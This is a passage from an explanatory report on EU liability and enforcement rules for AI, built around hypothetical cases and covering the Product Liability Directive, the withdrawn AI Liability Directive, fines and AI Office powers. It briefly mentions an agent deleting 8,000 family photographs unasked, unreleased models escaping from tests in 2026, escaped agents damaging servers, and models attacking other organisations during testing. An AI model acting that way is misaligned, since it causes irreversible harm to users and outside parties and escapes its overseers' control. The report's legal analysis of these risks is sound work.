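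The public can't expect perfection, though, and the directive doesn't specify what a court should compare the pump with. Suppose AI pumps cause three serious overdoses per 10,000 patients a year, while patients who work out their own doses have eight. D would argue that a pump which prevents five overdoses can't be defective. P would reply that a pump should be able to handle something as common as a walk. P's argument seems better, because D might have been able to avoid this failure even if the pump is safer on average.

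A court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Every pump with the May update runs the same software, so a judgment for P could make thousands of other patients' claims easier to prove.

#### How can P prove it?

In principle P must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. D has nearly all the evidence, so Article 9 lets P ask the court to order D to disclose it. P first has to present enough facts to make the claim plausible, such as the pump's record of the dose and the hospital's report. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect D's trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees a document. It can also make D present the evidence in an understandable form, which helps when the evidence is a very long log. D can also demand relevant evidence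 from P, such as a food diary.

This right applies only against the other party in the case. If the hospital holds important records and P isn't suing it, P has to rely on national rules. Countries will differ even on what defendants must disclose. Covington reports that Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information. Under Finland's draft, courts can only decide how a company presents the evidence it already has, and can't fine it for refusing.

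Article 10 requires a court to presume that the pump was defective if D fails to disclose evidence, if the pump obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, or if P shows that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury. The AI Act probably helps an injured person most through the third presumption, which covers, for instance, a product that lacks the logging functions the law requires. But the Act's high-risk rules for medical devices don't start until August 2028, so until then P would mostly have to look for breaches of medical device law.

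If the pump was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court must also presume the causal link. In very complex cases, if P faces excessive difficulties in proving the case despite D's disclosure, P only has to show that the defect, or the causal link, is *likely*. Suppose an expert puts the probability that the update caused the overdose at 60%. Many national courts normally demand a much higher probability, so P would usually lose, but here P could win. P doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the case hard to prove.

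D can rebut any of these presumptions, for example with evidence that P entered the wrong weight. P still bears the burden of proof, but it is lighter. According to Reed Smith, draft laws in Finland and Sweden describe the difficulties P must face in less demanding terms than the directive does, so the burden may be even lighter there. Courts may have to decide whether that is allowed, since member states generally cannot be stricter or more lenient than the directive.

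#### What can D say in its defence?

D might first argue that the pump worked perfectly when P bought it in January. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for defects that arise after the sale, but not if the cause is software under their control. D controls the pump for as long as it can send updates, even if it never sends any, so it can also be liable for failing to provide a necessary safety update. If P carelessly ignored an update that would have prevented the overdose, the court may reduce the compensation. If a hacker exploited a defect in the pump's security, D still owes P the full amount.

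D could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This *development risk defence* depends on the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not on what D knew. D can't rely on the unpredictability of large models if an already published test would have revealed the defect. It is less clear which date applies. Article 11 refers to the state of knowledge when the product went on the market "or" while D controlled it, and D would prefer the earlier date. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that D has to keep up with the research. Finland doesn't allow the defence, while Germany and most other countries with published drafts do.

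Complying with the law is a defence only if the legal requirements caused the defect. D can't escape liability just because its pump passed a conformity assessment.

A company is also not liable if it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. This would generally protect a developer whose unreleased model escapes from a test, as in several of the 2026 incidents. Organisations like Hugging Face couldn't claim under the directive anyway, because only individuals can.

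P has three years to sue from when P knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the pump went on the market, or 25 if the injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

### An agent deletes family photographs

Suppose a user asks M's general-purpose agent to free up space on a laptop, and it deletes 8,000 family photographs. The user would probably have had no claim against the manufacturer under the old rules, because nobody was hurt and the laptop still works. But the new directive counts the loss of private data as damage.

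The compensation may be small. If the user has a backup, there is no material loss. If a specialist recovers the files for €700, the user can claim that amount. The 1985 directive excluded the first €500 of property damage, but the new directive has no such threshold, so the user can claim even a €60 repair. If the photographs are permanently lost, they are hard to value, and whether the user can claim for their sentimental value depends on national law.

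The directive excludes photographs that the user also uses for work, such as one that a freelance photographer has put in both a portfolio and the family album. It treats property less strictly than data, so it covers a laptop used for both work and private purposes.

People can reasonably expect an agent to tell temporary files from family photographs, or to ask before it deletes something irreplaceable. This would weaken any objection by M that its agent did what the user asked. M's case would be stronger if the agent had displayed a clear list and the user had approved it without reading it. Even then, a court might reduce the compensation rather than refuse it, since M could easily have predicted that few people would read a list of 8,000 files. M can't rely on a clause in its terms of service that excludes liability for lost data.

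The directive covers products, including AI agents, that a company supplies free of charge in the course of business. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity, but not if the software is supplied in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for purposes such as advertising.

### An agent loses its user's money

Suppose the user gives M's agent a bank login to pay household bills, and it pays €4,000 to a fraudster who sent a fake invoice. Nobody is injured and nothing is damaged. The user could argue that the agent corrupted the data in the bank account, but the balance correctly records a payment that took place. The loss is purely economic, so the directive doesn't cover it.

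That gap is awkward because losing money is one of the most obvious risks when software makes payments. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the US bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers on 13 October that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent.

In the EU, the user might have three other claims. The first is a contract claim against M. EU consumer law requires a digital service to match the contract and to work as well as consumers can reasonably expect, but it leaves damages largely to national law. M's terms probably limit its liability, although courts can disregard terms that are unfair to consumers.

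The user could also ask the bank for a refund, because banks must generally refund payments that a customer didn't authorise. The bank would reply that the user authorised the agent to make payments, or was grossly negligent in sharing the login.

Finally, the user could sue M for negligence, though the result may depend on the country. Germany's general negligence rule protects life, health, property and similar rights, but normally not money alone. French law has no such list, so a negligent company can owe compensation for a purely financial loss. But if the user has a contract with the company, French law usually requires them to sue under the contract instead. The difference therefore matters most to people who have no contract with M, such as someone whose agent relied on false information from M's agent.

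A business has fewer protections. If an AI recruitment agent makes a candidate an offer €14,000 above the budget, the employer can only claim under its contract with the supplier, which may limit the supplier's liability to one year's licence fee.

### E rejects A because of a discriminatory ranking

A can't use the directive either, because discrimination alone doesn't count as damage. If the rejection made A clinically depressed, that would count as personal injury, but A would still have to convince a court that a CV-ranking program was "unsafe" and had caused the illness, and seems unlikely to succeed.

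A has a much better chance under equality law. If the ranking put women at a disadvantage without good reason, A can claim compensation from E. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), the Court of Justice held that compensation for sex discrimination in recruitment can't depend on whether the employer was at fault. E therefore can't defend itself by saying that it trusted S's software.

The same judgment allows national law to limit compensation to three months' salary for applicants who wouldn't have got the job even without the discrimination. The employer has to prove that the applicant wouldn't have got it. For the warehouse job, at €48,000 a year, the limit would be €12,000. It doesn't apply if A would have got the job without the discrimination.

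Evidence is a bigger problem for A than fault. Neither the directive's disclosure rules nor its presumptions apply to this claim. Equality law shifts the burden of proof to the employer, but only once A has presented facts that suggest discrimination.

A may also have a claim under Article 82 of the GDPR if E broke data protection law, for instance by rejecting A automatically when no exception allowed it. E must then pay for material and non-material damage unless it proves that it wasn't responsible in any way. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the claimant must have suffered actual damage, though it needn't be serious. A might get compensation for distress, but would find it harder to claim lost wages without evidence that E would have hired A under a lawful procedure.

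Applicants harmed by an ordinary mistake are in the worst position. If S's system misreads a PDF and ranks the best candidate last, there may be no discrimination, no breach of data protection law that caused a provable loss, and no contract. The candidate would have to rely on national fault law, and would face the same problems claiming for purely financial loss as the user whose agent paid a fraudster.

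IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the lawyer Peter Craddock as saying that victims of AI discrimination have remedies but need to look at national law, and that outcomes don't usually differ massively between countries. This is probably true of discrimination by employers, because EU law already sets most of the rules, but his claim is less convincing for careless mistakes by software companies.

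### The AI Liability Directive that never was

The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive would have made claims under national fault law easier. Suppose a company never tested its ranking system for bias, and someone sues it for negligence over a loss. The claimant has to prove that the company was careless, that this carelessness affected the ranking, and that the ranking led to the loss. The first two are hard to prove without access to the company's internal information and software.

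The proposal addressed both problems. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that national courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. If S refused, the court would have presumed that S had breached its duty of care. Under a separate "presumption of causality", the court would have presumed that S's fault caused the ranking if A had shown that S was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the ranking, and that the ranking had caused the damage. S could have rebutted both presumptions.

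This would have applied to deployers as well as providers, and to companies as well as individuals. It would also have covered more than the three kinds of damage in the Product Liability Directive. But national law would still have determined which losses A could claim, so a country that doesn't compensate financial losses caused by carelessness would not have had to start.

The proposal might not have helped A at all, because R was involved in the decision. Recital 15 excluded cases in which an AI system only gave information or advice to a human who then made the decision. E and S would both have argued that R rejected A and that the ranking was just advice. So a recruiter who spent 20 seconds on A's CV could have taken the case outside the new rules, even though those rules would have covered a fully automatic rejection. This seems the hardest of the proposal's weaknesses to defend.

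The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of an agreement, and formally withdrew it in October. An official told members of Parliament that the main reason was the difficulty of the proposal (Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*). Supporters of the proposal blamed lobbying by the technology industry. Axel Voss, the centre-right member who led Parliament's work on it, warned of a "Wild West" approach to liability.

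The proposal had many other opponents. Kosma Złotowski, a conservative who was drafting the opinion of Parliament's consumer protection committee, welcomed the withdrawal, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*. In May the committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary. Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* concludes that the proposal was weak from the start.

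The Commission's reason is plausible because the proposal had made little progress in more than two years, although much of that delay came from waiting for the AI Act. Parliament's legal affairs committee had planned to vote in January 2026, and Poland, then chairing the Council, had said it wanted to continue the work. An agreement was already unlikely, and the announcement made it much less likely.

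### The debate in October 2026

The incidents of summer 2026 revived the argument over liability. On 22 October, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen clashed over it in Parliament (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese social democrat, called the withdrawal of the liability directive "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, argued that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and the manufacturer has to pay. She wants a new liability act that also covers testing and development.

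Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat, had already joined Voss in asking the Commission to revive the proposal in an updated form (Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*). A few days before the debate, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Benifei in the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* about the gaps left by the withdrawal and how hard it is to assign responsibility when many companies contribute to a system. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risks, said in the same podcast that members such as Benifei, van Sparrentak and Voss saw gaps in how people and European businesses are protected when large AI companies run harmful experiments.

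On the other side, the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the Omnibus, said that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which haven't started to apply yet. The centre-right argues that Europe needs less regulation. The Commission largely agrees that no new law is needed. At the Dublin summit in October, Henna Virkkunen repeatedly said that the Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents.

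Kokalari has a point about timing. It is hard to know which liability rules are missing before most of the AI Act's high-risk duties apply and before any court has used the new Product Liability Directive. Companies also have to adapt to both laws at once. But the AI Act can't replace liability rules, because some people will need compensation even if the Act works perfectly.

The new directive leaves gaps in cases such as lost money, ordinary mistakes about people, and damage to companies. Van Sparrentak's comparison doesn't quite identify these gaps, because the manufacturer will have to pay under the directive if an AI system makes a charger explode, just as it would for a bad battery. Testing is a better example of a gap, because the directive excludes most products that never reached the market. If an escaped agent damages a company's servers, the company has to prove fault under national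 law, and reviving the 2022 proposal could have helped it do so.

Even within the industry, some support new rules. Stanciuc writes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

### Should companies pay even without a defect or fault?

Some reformers want to go beyond the Commission's 2022 proposal. In October 2020, Parliament asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI systems. Operators would have needed insurance and would have paid up to €2 million for deaths and injuries and up to €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. In its 2022 proposal, the Commission chose the milder approach of easing the burden of proof.

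In July 2025, a study for Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), returned to the idea, recommending strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. According to the study, neither the Product Liability Directive nor the withdrawn 2022 proposal deals adequately with the risks of these systems (Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*). According to MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025), Bertolini considers the proposal worse than having no legislation at all and recommends turning it into a strict liability rule.

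The main attraction is that a patient injured by a hospital's AI system would sue one operator and would need to show only that the system caused the injury. Nobody would have to examine the model's training or decide how careful the developer had been. The operator could then recover the money from whichever company was to blame, which it is much better placed to do than the patient. Companies would also have a reason to prevent accidents that a court would never have classed as negligent. CEPA argues similarly that the companies that create AI risks should bear the cost, because small businesses and citizens now bear most of it.

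One objection to strict liability is that it can discourage the use of AI even where AI is safer. Suppose that among 10,000 patients, doctors working without AI would injure 50, ten of them through negligence, and an AI system would injure 30. Each injury costs €50,000. If doctors are liable only for negligence but AI operators are liable for every injury, the hospital faces claims of €500,000 without AI and €1.5 million with it. It might reject a system that would prevent 20 injuries.

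But under the current rules, it is easy to overlook that without AI, the injuries cost €2.5 million in total, of which patients bear €2 million themselves. One solution is to treat injuries the same way whether or not AI was involved. The Nordic countries already do something like this through patient insurance, which compensates many avoidable injuries regardless of who was at fault.

Another objection is that small developers might not be able to get affordable insurance, because insurers have few past claims on which to base prices. Limits like those Parliament proposed would make the risk easier to insure, but the most seriously injured people might then receive less than they lost.

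The high-risk category is also a poor fit for liability rules. Legislators designed it to decide which systems need checks in advance, and it doesn't reliably identify the systems most likely to cause losses. M's general-purpose agent isn't normally high-risk, so a rule limited to high-risk systems wouldn't help the user who lost €4,000. A 2024 study by Parliament's research service suggested extending the AI Liability Directive to general-purpose systems and eventually replacing it with a regulation on liability for all software (European Parliament).

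Strict liability works least well for decisions about people. An overdose is always harmful, but when 400 people apply for one job, 399 will be rejected even if the ranking is perfect. The law can't make S or E compensate them all, so it has to define which rejections are wrongful. Equality law already does this for discrimination, and E's liability there doesn't depend on fault. A would gain more from better access to evidence than from another form of strict liability. P would gain more from Bertolini's proposal, especially if the pump had caused the injury without being defective.

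## Who enforces the duties, and what does a breach cost?

Public authorities are the main enforcers of the AI Act. Which authority is responsible depends largely on who made the model inside the AI system. S built its ranking system on M's model, so a national market surveillance authority supervises S, while the AI Office supervises M. If M sold a ranking system of its own, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the system.

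The original Act gave the AI Office powers over AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The Omnibus made the AI Office exclusively responsible for these systems and for those where the provider and the model's developer are different companies in the same group, so M can't choose its supervisor by selling the product through a subsidiary. It also added AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for some areas, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

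| Whose conduct | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| M, as provider of the model | AI Office |
| S, which built its system on M's model | National market surveillance authority |
| M or a company in its group, selling a ranking system built on M's model | AI Office |
| E, whichever of these systems it uses | National market surveillance authority |
| An EU institution that ranks applicants | European Data Protection Supervisor |
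| E's handling of A's personal data | National data protection authority |

If a national authority suspects a fault in a ranking system that M sells and E uses, it can act against E but has to ask the AI Office to act against M. The authority must give reasons for its request and send it through its country's *single point of contact*. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

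Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can't impose fines under the Act. The original Article 77 let them request records kept under the Act themselves, but since the Omnibus they have to go through the market surveillance authority. The European Union states in recital 36 that they keep any power they have under other laws to question a company directly. Where they have no such power, they now depend on how quickly and willingly the market surveillance authority acts.

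The AI Office's work also overlaps with that of the officials who enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, so it can examine ChatGPT under either law. Under recital 32 of the Omnibus, however, it may use information from one procedure in the other only if the company agrees. The Commission has sometimes been able to act sooner under the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 it used that law to open an investigation into X after sexualised images made with the Grok chatbot appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Act's ban on systems that generate such images started eleven months later.

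### How many countries are ready?

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name at least one market surveillance authority and one notifying authority, which approves the independent bodies that assess products. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine of the 27 had named both by 17 June 2026. Another 12 had named one of them, announced plans or drafted a law. The other six had named neither.

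The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported a similar figure in March, with eight single points of contact on the Commission's list. An undated version of the list, in the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, also has eight, three of which still needed final national approval. A missing contact point matters more since the Omnibus, because national authorities need a contact point to send a case to the AI Office.

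None of these counts measures staff or money. Ireland, among the first countries to get ready, named about 15 authorities (Euronews (2025)). Spreading the work puts experts in banking or medicine in charge of AI in their own fields, but each authority then needs someone who can test an AI system. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission was still reminding governments to give their authorities adequate resources (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)). The Commission can take a member state to court for failing to name an authority.

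The AI Office is small too. It had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The Omnibus provides that the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but sets no amount, leaving that to the same budget procedure. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate its few enforcers on the companies with the most capable models. That is probably the best use of them, but a company like M, just below the threshold for systemic risk, would then have little to fear from the office.

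### The maximum fines

Article 99 sets the maximum fines for AI systems, and Article 101 sets those for general-purpose models. Each maximum is either a fixed amount or a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous year. For a large company, the higher of the two applies.

Small and medium-sized companies get the lower figure under Article 99. The Omnibus extended this rule to *small mid-caps*, companies that are still fairly small but too large to count as small or medium-sized, except when they use a prohibited practice. Article 101 has no such rule.

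The table shows this calculation for a large company with €2 billion in turnover, a small mid-cap with €100 million, and a small company with €10 million.

| Breach | Ceiling | €2 billion turnover | €100 million | €10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% | €140 million | €35 million | €700,000 |
| Operators' duties, including transparency | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €3 million | €300,000 |
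| False or misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% | €20 million | €1 million | €100,000 |
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | €15 million or 3% | €60 million | €15 million | €15 million |

A developer with €10 million in turnover could in theory be fined one and a half times its annual turnover for a breach involving its model, but at most 3% for one involving a high-risk system. The requirement that fines be proportionate should prevent the most extreme outcomes. Misleading the authorities also carries a higher fine when the subject is a model, because Article 101 treats it like any other breach by a model provider. The large company could be fined €60 million for a false answer about a model and €20 million for one about a ranking system.

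These are maximums. Under Article 99, authorities have to consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether it was intentional. An employer that gave R enough time to read the CVs should therefore pay less than one that never appointed an overseer. Article 101 allows a fine only if the model provider acted intentionally or negligently.

The €15 million ceiling applies to a list of duties that includes the deployer's duties in Article 26, but not the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 or the explanation that A can demand under Article 86. Member states must set their own penalties for those, so ignoring A's request could cost E more in one country than in another. The Omnibus added to the list the duties of original providers and suppliers to help the companies that depend on them. It also lets the AI Office apply the ceiling when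 a company whose systems it supervises breaches any duty. Each state decides whether public bodies can be fined at all.

#### Would the fines deter anyone?

Suppose S has a turnover of €10 million, and testing its system properly for bias would cost €150,000. S thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that an authority would discover the missing tests and impose the maximum fine of €300,000. The expected fine is €30,000, so a company that weighed only the money would skip the tests. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would run them, because its expected fine for the same omission would be €6 million.

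The rule for small companies protects them from ruin but gives them only a weak financial reason to comply. S would lose much more from having to take its ranking system off the market than from a fine. If the system brings in all of S's revenue, a one-in-ten chance of withdrawal means an expected loss of €1 million a year in sales.

### Powers other than fines

National authorities can demand documents, data sets and, where necessary, source code. They can also order a company to correct its system. If that doesn't work, they can restrict the system or order its withdrawal or recall. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall also requires the provider to take back or disable the copies customers already have.

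The AI Office has similar powers over general-purpose models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks them among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI. But the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with the company, and uses its formal powers only when these are not enough (European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

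| Power over model providers | What it allows | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | Yes, since 24 August |
| Access to the model | Evaluate it, with outside experts if necessary | None |
| Corrective measures | Require compliance or a reduction of systemic risk | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Limit or end the model's availability in the EU | None |
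| Fine | Up to the ceiling in Article 101 | None |

The AI Office's first requests for information were headed "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers whose models pose systemic risk got extra questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) put the number of recipients in the dozens. OpenAI and Anthropic have since received further questions about their models' attacks on other organisations during testing.

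The Commission has at least talked about the strongest measures. On 11 September its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But a recall could also harm companies that had done nothing wrong. If M had to withdraw its model, S's ranking system would stop working and E would lose it in the middle of a recruitment round. And if M had published the model for anyone to download, no order could retrieve all the copies.

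The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over the AI *systems* it supervises. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. It can make a company's promises legally binding and, if it finds a breach, charge the company for the cost of supervision. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to comply. The wording of the limit is unclear, but the most natural reading is up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with €2 billion in annual turnover, that is about €274,000 a day. At that rate, the total would exceed the maximum fine of €60 million after a little over seven months.

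The Act's chapter on models does not provide for inspections or daily penalties. So although the AI Office can search M's offices for evidence about M's ranking system, it apparently cannot search them for evidence about the underlying model, where many of the risks originate.

### Duties that nobody can enforce yet

No authority can act against S or E for breaching the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027, and none can punish them afterwards for what they did before that date. The wait will be much longer for some systems, because Article 111 exempts those already on the market.

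| When E rejects A | The ranking system | Do the high-risk rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Any | No |
| January 2028 | First sold after 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| January 2028 | First sold in November 2027, design unchanged | No |
| September 2030 | The same older system, at a private employer | Probably not |
| September 2030 | The same older system, at a ministry | Yes |

The fourth row is uncertain because the 2030 deadline covers systems "intended to be used by public authorities". If S sells the same product to ministries and private companies, it may have to make the whole product comply by then, which would benefit A whether A's employer is public or private.

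The exemption ends once the design changes significantly, which recital 177 of the original Act equates with a substantial modification. But an older system never had an initial conformity assessment, so there is no agreed baseline to measure the change against. S has an incentive to call every update minor, and an authority would need to know what the system looked like in 2027 to prove otherwise.

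Article 111 is also worded more broadly than its purpose requires. It exempts the operators of older high-risk systems from "this Regulation", except for the prohibitions, and not just from the high-risk chapter. Taken literally, it would also deprive A of the right to an explanation under Article 86. A court might read it more narrowly, since recital 39 of the Omnibus describes it as a way to avoid additional requirements and certification for existing products.

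Other authorities can act in the meantime. If E rejects applicants automatically without a valid exception, a data protection authority can already fine it up to 4% of its turnover under the GDPR, or €80 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. That is more than the AI Act's maximum fine for a deployer.

### Was the delay justified?

The legislators blamed the delay on standards and national authorities not being ready in time, and argued that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. S could have spent a lot of money on its own method of measuring bias, only for a standard to recommend a different one a year later. A duty is also worth less to A in a country with no authority to enforce it.

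But the rules for general-purpose models started on time in August 2025 without standards. The Commission had not requested standards for them by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's briefing, and pointed companies to the Code of Practice instead. The governments that were late in naming their authorities also voted for the delay, so their lateness is a rather weak excuse for it.

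Some critics object that the delay leaves people unprotected. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor expressed concern about it and asked the legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. More than a hundred civil society groups and trade unions had already opposed the Commission's wider plans to loosen its digital laws. Raposo, by contrast, considers the duties themselves excessive. If that is right, the delay only postpones the burden on companies until December 2027.

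The case for delay is much stronger for S than for E. S needs to know how to measure accuracy and bias, and a standard would help. But E doesn't need a technical standard to tell A that it uses AI, to appoint someone like R or to give that person enough time. The legislators could have postponed the provider's technical requirements and let these simpler duties start in August 2026. E would have found it awkward to oversee a system that S hadn't designed for oversight, but it could still have told A about the ranking.

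Political pressure from the United States can also weaken enforcement. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, and threatened it with severe consequences. Researchers and civil society groups still urged the Commission to use its new powers firmly. Touzet thinks the first three to six months are likely to shape enforcement for years. Four months in, the Commission has asked many questions, and Axel Voss, a member of Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, has complained that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like (Uuk). It seems a little early to judge, since the Commission needs answers before it can prove a breach, but at most two months remain of the period Touzet describes.
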